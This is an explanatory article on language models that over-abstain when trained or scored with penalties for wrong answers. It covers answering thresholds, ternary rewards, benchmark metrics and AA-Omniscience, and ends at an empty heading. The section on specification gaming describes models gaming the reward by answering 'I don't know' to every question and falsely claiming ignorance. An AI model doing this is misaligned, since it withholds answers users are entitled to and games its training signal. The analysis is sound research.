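# Over-abstention: language models that learn to say "I don't know" or give up when wrong answers are penalised

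## What does it mean for a language model to abstain too much?

A language model over-abstains when it declines questions that it would have done better to answer. This happens mostly in models that developers have trained to make fewer false statements. Language models write fluent text whether or not they have the facts, and researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy is a training score that deducts points for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know". False answers become rarer under such scores, but some models also stop giving answers they would have got right, and a few end up declining every question. Getting these models to answer more often risks bringing back the guesses that the penalty was meant to prevent.

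Suppose a model attempts 100 factual questions and gets 50 right. After training, it declines 60 of them and attempts the other 40, getting 30 right and 10 wrong. These counts aren't enough to tell whether the model improved, because they don't show how much harm an error does or which questions the model declined.

Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the error penalty. The model scored 50 − 50λ before training and scores 30 − 10λ after it. Training therefore lowered its score from 50 to 30 if λ = 0, but raised it from 0 to 20 if λ = 1. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.5.

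Now suppose that the 40 attempted answers are the same ones the model gave before. Of the 60 questions it now declines, it previously got 20 right and 40 wrong. Perhaps it had a one-in-three chance on each of the 60 and no way to distinguish them. At λ = 1, each attempt would have lost a third of a point on average, so it was right to decline them all. Or perhaps it could reliably answer 20 of them and always got the other 40 wrong. It could then have scored 40 points instead of 20 by also attempting those 20 and declining only the other 40. In that case, training would have improved the model but still left it abstaining too much.

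### The basic terms

An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or "not enough information", but the line between abstaining and answering is not always clear. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, describes a spectrum that includes partial abstentions, where the model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. A scoring rule has to count such a response as either an abstention or an answer.

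Coverage is the share of questions the model attempts, and conditional accuracy is the share of attempted questions it gets right. In the example, coverage fell from 100% to 40% while conditional accuracy rose from 50% to 75%. The average score per question is coverage × (a − λ(1 − a)), where a is conditional accuracy. Either coverage or conditional accuracy can mislead on its own. A model can raise its conditional accuracy by declining everything except the easiest questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that always abstains has no defined error rate, because it gives no answers.

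Over-abstention is abstaining on questions where an attempt would have scored higher, on average, under the scoring rule in force. The average matters because one lucky guess doesn't show that attempting was the better choice. The scoring rule matters because the same "I don't know" can be right when errors are penalised heavily and wrong when they are penalised lightly. This definition is stricter than some measures in use. Wen and colleagues list an "over-conservativeness score", the share of questions the model declines among those that human labellers say it should answer. If labellers considered all 100 questions in the example answerable, a model that declined 60 would score 60% whether it was right to decline them all or was sure of the answers to 20 of them.

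Safety refusal looks like abstention but happens for a different reason. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where a model declines a harmful request that it may be able to fulfil, from epistemic abstention, where it lacks the basis for a reliable answer. Refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous is also a fault, but it is separate from over-abstention and has little to do with how heavily factual errors are penalised.

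The other kind concerns questions that have no answer. A passage may not contain the fact a question asks for, a maths problem may have no solution, or a question may rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests how models handle such questions, counts abstention as the desired behaviour. Abstaining on them is not over-abstention by definition either, since no attempt could earn the point for a right answer. The trouble arises with questions that do have answers, which the model may or may not be able to give.

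### How training changes the decision to answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give the responses that developers have supplied for a set of questions. To teach abstention, developers must decide beforehand which questions the model should answer with "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one such training set by sampling 256 answers to each question and relabelling the question "I don't know" if none was correct. They call this baseline R-Tuning, after an earlier method. The labels reflect what the model could do before training, and they stay fixed while the model changes.

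In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, usually several per question, instead of copying given ones. A grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the version in which the grader automatically checks each answer against a known solution. It may compare strings or use a second language model to judge whether the two answers match. Because the model learns from its own samples, training cannot reinforce a response that the model never produces. For example, in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model that stopped abstaining entirely in a first phase of training never resumed in a second phase that rewarded abstention.

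A binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives a point for a right answer and none for a blank. A student who always guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable student who admits to not knowing. They argue that most of the field's benchmarks work like this exam, and that models therefore learn to bluff. A ternary reward scores abstentions separately from wrong answers, most often with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that with these values, abstaining has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below one half.

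A score is hard to learn from by itself, because zero points is a good result on a question where every other attempt failed and a poor one where the others succeeded. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how far an answer scored above or below a baseline, and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. GRPO, which most of the abstention experiments discussed here use, samples a group of answers to one question from the model and takes their average score as the baseline. It subtracts this average from each answer's score and, in its standard form, divides the result by the spread of the group's scores.

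Wei and colleagues give an example with one abstention and one wrong answer. Under their binary reward, both score −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1, so training makes abstaining more likely. If the wrong answer is replaced with a right one, the abstention scores below the average and training makes it less likely. When all the answers in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero, so a model that has come to abstain every time also learns nothing from its answers.

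Many training recipes add a KL anchor, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, typically the model before training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The anchor slows all changes to the model, including those the developers want.

Gao and colleagues applied several of these methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns of figures are their percentages, and the last two are calculated from those.

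| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Points per 100 questions at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 41.2 | −16.6 |
| R-Tuning (supervised) | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 57.4 | 6.4 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 12.6 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 23.4 |

R-Tuning comes closest to the example at the start, because the model lost more than a third of its right answers and about two thirds of its wrong ones. The ternary reward did better on both counts. It also scores higher than the binary reward when the penalty for an error is more than about two thirds of a point, and lower when the penalty is smaller.

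The ternary-trained model may have abstained too much. It attempted only 46.4% of the questions, while the binary-trained model answered 56.3% correctly, so it must have declined at least 9.9% of all questions that the binary-trained model got right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Whether declining the rest was over-abstention depends on how often the ternary-trained model would have answered them correctly, which can't be worked out from the overall percentages.

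### Silence as specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

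Like flipping the Lego block, blanket abstention exploits a gap between the score and what the developers want. They want a model that answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't, but the score counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model can therefore avoid every wrong answer by always outputting "I don't know", a degenerate case that Kalai and colleagues mention in passing. Abstaining is also easier than flipping a block, which takes some control of an arm. A model can say "I don't know" to any question without knowing the subject, and it never scores below zero for doing so.

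In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show why abstaining is attractive by adding λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to every reward, which doesn't change how the options compare. Abstaining then earns a certain λ, a right answer earns 1 + λ, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The model is choosing between a certain reward and a gamble whose odds depend on its skill. A reward intended to produce honesty can lead a model to abstain on questions it could answer, which Bottman and Oblomkov call "claiming ignorance falsely".

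Always abstaining can be hard to beat. Terven and colleagues tested nine ways of getting Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer selectively, including a prompt, four variants of reinforcement learning and a separately trained component that decided which answers to release. The penalty for a wrong answer was roughly two to six times the reward for a right one. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, all nine methods averaged below zero, the best at −0.012 per question, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher than any of them.

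### When the reward is wrong and when the learning is wrong

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That diagnosis is only sometimes correct for models that abstain too much.

Suppose the model that got 50 of 100 questions right before training has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, and can tell which half a question belongs to. If λ is 10, answering a question from the 90% half earns 0.9 − 1.0, or −0.1 points on average, so the best policy is to abstain on all 100 questions. A model that does this has learned to maximise its reward, and if the developers wanted it to answer at 90% confidence, they chose the wrong reward.

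If λ is 1 instead, an attempt at a good question earns 0.8 points on average, so a model that answers those 50 questions and declines the others can expect 40 points. A model that declines every question gets none. The reward as written favoured the behaviour the developers wanted, but training did not produce it, so this is a failure of learning. It is not specification gaming in the strict sense either, because the model that always declines does badly even by the literal score.

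Gao and colleagues report what looks like such a failure. In one configuration, training with the +1, 0, −1 reward quickly made the model abstain on 100% of questions. In their main experiments, however, both models they studied finished with positive scores under the same reward.

A badly set reward and a failure of learning can produce models that abstain in the same way, but the two problems need different fixes. If the reward is badly set, so that abstaining earns the most, a better training algorithm only makes the model learn to abstain more reliably, and the developers have to change the reward. If learning failed, the reward may be fine, and the fault lies in how training samples answers, compares them or moves from one stage to the next. Guessing under a binary reward is a clear case of a badly set reward, because guessing is what earns the model the most.

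The test, then, is what the best policy open to the model would have scored, which depends on how well the model can judge its own chances of being right. If the model in the example could not tell its good questions from its bad ones, it would have to treat every attempt as having an even chance of being right. Abstaining on every question would then be its best policy at any λ above 1, although a model with the same knowledge and better judgement would score higher by answering the good questions as long as λ stayed below 9.

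The best policy can also change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov studied rewards set slightly too low for the starting model, so that abstaining for a guaranteed reward was at first better than attempting. Practice raised the success rate of attempts, and in some runs attempting became the better choice. In others, the model stopped attempting before that could happen. I doubt that such a reward is clearly right or wrong, since it is too low for the model at the start of training but high enough for the model it could become.

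A reward can also be wrong when its numbers are well chosen, because it depends on the grader. Terven and colleagues graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted wordings, then had a person review 150 responses with ChatGPT's help. Of the 62 responses that the matching had marked as errors, the reviewer judged 40 to be correct. The sample was not random, so the grader's overall error rate is unknown. But marking right answers as wrong makes attempts seem less likely to succeed, so a model trained on those grades can learn to abstain on questions it can answer.

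## When does a scoring rule make "I don't know" the best response?

Abstaining is the best response when the model's chance of being right is too low for an attempt to pay. How low is too low depends on three numbers. Suppose a right answer earns c points, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer earns w, and the model has probability p of being right if it tries. Abstaining earns a for certain, while attempting earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. Attempting is better when

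pc + (1 − p)w > a, which rearranges to p > (a − w)/(c − w).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Its numerator is the score for abstaining minus the score for a wrong answer, and its denominator is the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one. For the rule used so far, with c = 1, a = 0 and w = −λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold | Average score for an attempt with a 90% chance of being right |
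|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −1.1 |

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the odds of being right are better than λ to 1. The last step in the table, from λ = 9 to λ = 20, raises the threshold by only about five percentage points, but it halves the highest risk of error at which answering is still the better choice, from 10% to just under 5%.

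The result long predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The system should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a fixed threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule in terms of costs. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A rejection cost of 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold λ/(1 + λ), so 0.2 corresponds to λ = 4.

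The same paper points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability of a correct answer is above the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A model could therefore abstain perfectly without an accurate estimate of its confidence, as long as it puts each question on the correct side of the threshold.

Adding the same number to all three rewards, as Bottman and Oblomkov do, leaves the threshold unchanged because the number cancels out of both differences in the formula. Multiplying all three by the same positive number also leaves it unchanged. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 set the same 50% threshold as 2, 1 and 0, or 10, 5 and 0. Raising only the abstention reward raises the threshold, to 75% if "I don't know" earns half a point while right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1. The equivalent error penalty for any three rewards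 is λ = (a − w)/(c − a), which equals 3 here, so giving half a point for abstaining has the same effect on the best policy as tripling the penalty for errors.

### When silence scores best

Suppose a model has 30 questions to answer. It has a 90% chance of being right on ten of them, 60% on another ten and 20% on the last ten, and it can tell the three groups apart. Its average score for attempting a question is p − λ(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right and λ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

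| Chance of being right | Average score per attempt at λ = 1 | Average score per attempt at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −3 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −7 |

At λ = 1, the best policy is to attempt the first two groups and decline the third. The model can then expect 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, for an expected score of 10. Attempting everything would give an expected score of 4, and declining everything would score 0.

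At λ = 9 no policy can expect a score above zero. Attempting the 90% group breaks even, and attempting either of the others loses points, so answering nothing ties with answering only the 90% group. Most users would prefer the second policy, which gets about nine of its ten answers right, but both have the same expected score. A developer who wants a model to answer when it is 90% sure has to set λ somewhat below 9. At λ = 4, for example, attempting the 90% group earns an expected five points, so answering nothing is again a mistake.

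In general, declining every question is optimal only if the penalty λ is at least as large as the model's odds of being right on the questions it is most sure of. Those odds are 9 to 1 if the model is 90% sure and 99 to 1 if it is 99% sure. If the model can identify even a few questions where its odds exceed λ, it can score higher by answering only those.

Since abstaining always scores zero, a model that abstains on every question is over-abstaining if training could have produced a policy that scores above zero. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, each copy with a different error penalty λ. The copy trained at λ = 20 declined every puzzle. But when they rescored the copy trained at λ = 10 with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle. Leaving aside a separate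 deduction for badly formatted responses, training could evidently reach a much better policy than constant abstention, so the λ = 20 copy was over-abstaining even under a very harsh rule.

When every method that researchers try scores below zero, as happened with Terven and colleagues' nine methods, abstaining scores better than all of them. That doesn't prove abstaining is the best response, because a method they haven't tried might score above zero.

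A model can also miss the best policy because its estimate of p, its chance of being right, is inaccurate. An attempt scores (1 + λ)(p − t) on average, where t is the threshold, so a wrong decision loses few points when p is close to t and more as the gap grows. Wrongly declining a question loses at most one point on average, when the model was certain to be right, while wrongly attempting one can lose up to λ points. At λ = 9, attempting a question because the estimate is too high can therefore lose nine times as much as declining one because the estimate is too low.

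Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. If a classifier overestimates its chances on one class and underestimates them on another, it will accept some inputs it should reject and reject some it should accept, and no single threshold can fix both errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class. On images of farmland with five types of ground cover, this gave higher accuracy than a single threshold when both methods rejected the same share of pixels, up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds using the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. Likewise, a language model that is overconfident about dates and underconfident about geography will guess too much about dates and abstain too much about geography, whatever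 value λ takes.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Under a binary reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer (a = w), so the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the question, because some answer must have at least a small chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. A random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. With an error penalty of more than 1/364, the guess's average score would be negative.

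Kalai and colleagues base their claim that most benchmarks reward guessing on a review of ten influential ones, nine of which gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated "fair" that contains factual errors. They conclude that more hallucination tests won't solve the problem as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

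The proof covers only the best way to take such a test. It doesn't show that benchmark grading makes models guess. That also depends on how much developers use benchmark scores to choose their training data, methods and models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper in *Nature*, that developers do this throughout the process. In their example, ranking two OpenAI models by accuracy appears to put them in the wrong order. The figures are percentages of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark.

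| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When the models aren't told how they will be scored, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy by 4.6 points but makes almost four times as many errors. Any error penalty above about 0.08 would reverse the ranking. Telling both models to guess also reverses it, which suggests that GPT-5-mini trailed because it abstained, not because it knew less.

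The figures also give a rough idea of whether GPT-5-mini had been abstaining too much. When told to guess, it attempted another 61.7% of the questions. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the newly attempted ones right. Declining all of these was then better than answering all of them at any penalty above roughly a tenth of a point per wrong answer, though it may have been able to answer some of them reliably.

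### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each benchmark question. A question might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for λ. A confidence target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% gives 9.

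The *Nature* paper calls such questions "open rubric" questions and offers a second way to word them. The model earns L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and nothing for an error, instead of losing L points for an error. The two versions lead to the same decisions, since one is the other shifted and rescaled, but the threshold is easier to see in the second. With a penalty of 3, for example, "I don't know" earns 75% credit, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%.

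The main reason to state the penalty is that otherwise no single model can be best at every penalty. In the 30-question example, a model that attempts everything scores highest at λ = 0, one that declines the hardest ten scores highest at λ = 1, and one that declines everything scores highest at any penalty above 9, so the ranking under a hidden penalty depends on its value. If the question states the penalty, one model can behave in whichever of these ways scores highest. Benchmark designers then don't have to agree on the correct penalty, and can even choose it at random. They can also vary the penalty and check whether the model declines the right questions each time. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration.

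For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucinations. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the scoring wasn't stated, the method lowered all four models' accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

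At zero penalty, the improvement of one or two points could come from a change in the method as much as from stating the rule. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. At a penalty of 1, the method helped all four models whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. The experiment therefore supports penalising errors more clearly than it supports stating the penalty.

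Open rubrics also depend on models adjusting to the stated penalty, and models do this unevenly. As the *Nature* paper acknowledges, people asking ordinary questions rarely say how confident they want the model to be.

### Why people leave blanks that cost them marks

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, a practice called negative marking or formula scoring. The usual deduction for a question with n options is 1/(n − 1) of a mark, which puts the threshold for answering at 1/n, the chance of a blind guess being right. With four options, a student who can rule out one gains a ninth of a mark on average by guessing among the other three. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that for a student who wants the highest expected score, answering is therefore always at least as good as leaving a blank. Students still leave blanks, and *The Effect of the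 Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, a study of medical exams with a "don't know" option, describes risk-averse students choosing that option even when they have partial knowledge. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* raises the concern that negative marking disadvantages women if they are more averse to risk, and reports that another scoring method narrowed a gap between men and women in blank answers.

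Risk aversion can explain this because a student may care about more than the average score. They may dislike losing a mark more than they like gaining one, or a few unlucky guesses may make them fail the exam. How the rule is presented may matter too. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* applies a theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, so a rule that takes marks away for errors can feel different from an equivalent rule that gives marks for blanks. None of this applies to a learner that maximises expected reward, because for that learner a point lost exactly cancels a point gained, and adding a constant to every reward makes no difference. If it declines questions where its chance of being right is above the threshold, the cause must be its estimate of that chance or how training went.

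Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend scoring exams by counting only right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, partly because students differ in their motives and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005) goes further and calls such penalties "irrational". These arguments concern measuring what students know, and a wrong exam answer hurts only the student, whereas a language model's wrong answer can mislead someone who relies on it. The objection still has some force for benchmarks, because a score with a penalty depends on both what a model knows and how well it judges what it knows. Testing the same model at zero penalty and at higher penalties helps to separate the two.

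### Choosing the penalty

An examiner can calculate the penalty from the number of options, but a developer training a model for open-ended questions has no such formula. The *Nature* paper points out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any confidence threshold between 0% and 100%.

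To set the penalty λ = (a − w)/(c − a), a developer needs to estimate how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and how much better a right answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer saves a user ten minutes, a wrong one wastes an hour, and "I don't know" wastes five minutes because the user has to start looking elsewhere. The penalty should then be (60 − 5)/(10 + 5), or about 3.7, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 79%. A developer who forgot that "I don't know" also wastes time would set λ to 6 and the threshold to 86%. The model would decline questions it was, say, 82% likely to get right, even though users would lose less time on average if it answered them.

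If the user can reliably check any answer in three minutes, the threshold drops to 20%. A wrong answer then wastes those three minutes in addition to the five lost by having no answer, while a right answer still saves seven. The threshold is now the checking time divided by the 15-minute difference between having a right answer and having none, so it would be 80% if checking took twelve minutes. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise treat λ as covering both the consequences of errors and the effort of checking, which they note can take from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. A model should guess often when a computer can check its answers with almost no effort.

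Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis. At λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right, and an answer with a 98% chance of being right loses about one point on average. That may be sensible if a doctor takes over whenever the model abstains. For someone who can't see a doctor, having no answer may be much worse, and the same penalty would be too high. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and consider it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm. A single λ also treats all errors alike, although, as the *Nature* paper notes, overstating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than making up the meaning of an acronym.

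Older work on classifiers often assumes that someone is available to take the rejected cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes handing them to a human expert, which makes the cost of abstaining fairly easy to estimate from the expert's time. When people can't quantify how much an error matters, they can limit the share of cases the system may reject, as Fumera and colleagues do. But such a limit still implies a penalty for errors. In the 30-question example, a developer who wants the model to decline exactly the hardest ten questions has implicitly chosen a penalty between 0.25 and 1.5.

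The person who sets λ usually doesn't bear most of these consequences. Wrong answers hurt users, or their patients and clients, and users have to look elsewhere when the model abstains. The developer is affected indirectly and unevenly. An embarrassing falsehood can lead to complaints or a lawsuit, while a useful answer that the model never gave is hard to notice, so the developer has a reason to set a higher penalty than users would choose. But competition on benchmarks that count only right answers gives the developer a reason to set no penalty at all.

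## How is unnecessary abstention measured, and how do current models score?

An abstention leaves no answer to grade, so counting abstentions can't show how many were unnecessary. The direct test is to ask the model the declined questions again, tell it that it must answer, and count how many it gets right.

That count alone can't show whether the model was wrong to decline. The model in the opening example would get about 20 of its 60 declined questions right if it had a one-in-three chance on each, or if it could reliably answer 20 of them. At λ = 1, it was abstaining too much only in the second case.

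A tester can tell these cases apart by repeated sampling. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the tester can ask the same question ten times and use the share of right answers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. The tester compares this estimate with the answering threshold, which is 50% at λ = 1. Nine right answers out of ten suggest that the model should have attempted the question, while only one suggests that it was right to decline.

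Ten samples give a noisy estimate for questions near the threshold. If a model gets a question right exactly half the time, it will give eight or more right answers in 5.5% of such tests, so about 55 out of 1,000 such questions would look like clear cases of over-abstention. The tester can correct for this by using one batch of samples to pick out suspicious questions and a fresh batch to estimate the model's chance of answering them correctly.

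One right answer among many samples is weak evidence that a model should have answered. A model with a 5% chance of being right per attempt will give at least one right answer in 64 tries 96% of the time, yet at λ = 1 each try loses 0.9 points on average. Wei and colleagues' supervised baseline has the same problem, because it relabelled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time would escape that label 92% of the time. The rule may be reasonable for keeping needless abstentions out of training data, but as a measure of over-abstention it would count many sensible abstentions as mistakes.

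Forcing a model to answer may also make it reason for longer or guess more carelessly, and a model heavily trained to abstain may still output "I don't know". Counting those replies as failures understates what the model could have answered. Training may also have damaged the model's ability to answer, in which case its abstentions look justified because its forced answers are wrong. Running the same test on copies of the model from before and after training separates lost ability from needless abstention.

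### What the summary scores reward

Forced-answer tests take extra work, and many evaluations instead combine the shares of right (T), declined (U) and wrong (F) responses into one score. The three shares add up to 100%.

Suppose a model has T = 9.3%, U = 87.4% and F = 3.3%, and gets 30% of all the questions right when a test forces it to answer every one. The table compares this model with one that always abstains and with the same model forced to answer everything. All figures are percentages, except those in the first row, which are points per 100 questions.

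| Measure | Declines 87.4% | Always abstains | Forced to answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong | 6.0 | 0 | −40 |
| Rely | 20.3 | 0 | 30 |
| RA-F1 | 16.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Abstention precision | 76.3 | 70 | undefined |
| Abstention recall | 95.3 | 100 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the average score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong answers (T − F). By this measure, the model scores much higher with its current abstentions than it would if it answered every question.

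The Rely score is (1 − U)(1 − F) + U·T. It is a weighted average of the share of questions without a false answer (1 − F) and the share answered correctly (T), where the weight on T is the share of questions the model declines (U). For the example, Rely is 0.126 × 0.967 + 0.874 × 0.093, which comes to 0.122 + 0.081, or 20.3%.

Because the three shares add up to one, the formula simplifies to T + U(1 − U). Rely is the share of right answers plus a bonus for abstaining that peaks at 25 points when the model declines half the questions. For a model that never abstains, declining a first question raises Rely unless the answer was certain to be right. Once a model declines more than half, replacing an abstention with an answer that is certain to be wrong also raises Rely. A model that declines half the questions and gets the rest wrong scores 25%, which beats the 20.3% in the example. Rely does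 penalise a model for declining most questions, but it doesn't measure whether the model could have answered them.

RA-F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy (T) and conditional accuracy. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for few right answers by being very selective. In the example, accuracy of 9.3% and conditional accuracy of 73.8% give an RA-F1 of 16.5%. The formula reduces to 2T/(1 + A), where A is coverage, so an attempt raises RA-F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. At a score of 16.5%, any chance above about 8% is enough. The threshold can never exceed 50%, so RA-F1 is a poor guide for uses in which errors are especially harmful. Conditional accuracy is undefined for a model that always abstains, so the zero in the table is a convention.

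Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and abstention recall is how often the model abstained when abstaining was justified. For unanswerable questions, researchers can use the dataset's labels to decide which abstentions were justified. For ordinary questions, they can count an abstention as justified if the model answers wrongly when forced to answer, as in the table. The example model abstained on 87.4% of all questions. When forced to answer, it got another 20.7% of all questions right, so its abstentions were justified on 66.7% of all questions, which gives a precision of 76.3%. The remaining 23.7% of its abstentions may be over-abstention, although some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses.

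A model that always abstains scores 100% on recall. Combining recall with precision only partly corrects this when the questions are hard. The harmonic mean of the two is 84.7% for the example model and 82.4% for one that always abstains.

The choice of measure also determines whether the example model looks better or worse than the version that answers everything. It scores lower on Rely and RA-F1, but 46 points higher on correct minus wrong. Depending on which score they read, someone could conclude that the model needs to answer far more questions or that its abstentions are useful.

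All of these measures depend on the grader's accuracy. At λ = 1, a model should attempt a question if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If its chance is 55% but an automated judge marks one in ten right answers as wrong, the chance appears to be 49.5%, and a needless abstention looks justified. The string matching that Terven and colleagues checked by hand made errors of this kind, and language models used as judges make other errors.

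### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. Models therefore probably abstain more often on this set than on everyday questions.

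Models answer from memory, without search, and are instructed to be clear if they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This instruction ranks abstaining above a wrong answer but doesn't give the size of the penalty, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before answering.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives. The scores depend on how its instructions define these categories. In one worked example, a response admits to not knowing who devised a thought experiment but suggests two people, one of them correct. The grader should count this as not attempted. In another example, "1.5" counts as incorrect when the full version number is 1.5.0. The instructions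 are inconsistent about rounding. "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

The benchmark's main score is correct minus wrong, on a scale from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers count as zero, like abstentions. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a hallucination rate, defined as

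hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

This rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, which covers a Google model with a rate of 91%, warns readers against this mistake.

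The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or had errors. The set now has 3,000 questions. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions differ by an average of only 0.2 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so memorising published questions is unlikely to explain high rankings.

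### Scores from late 2025 to late 2026

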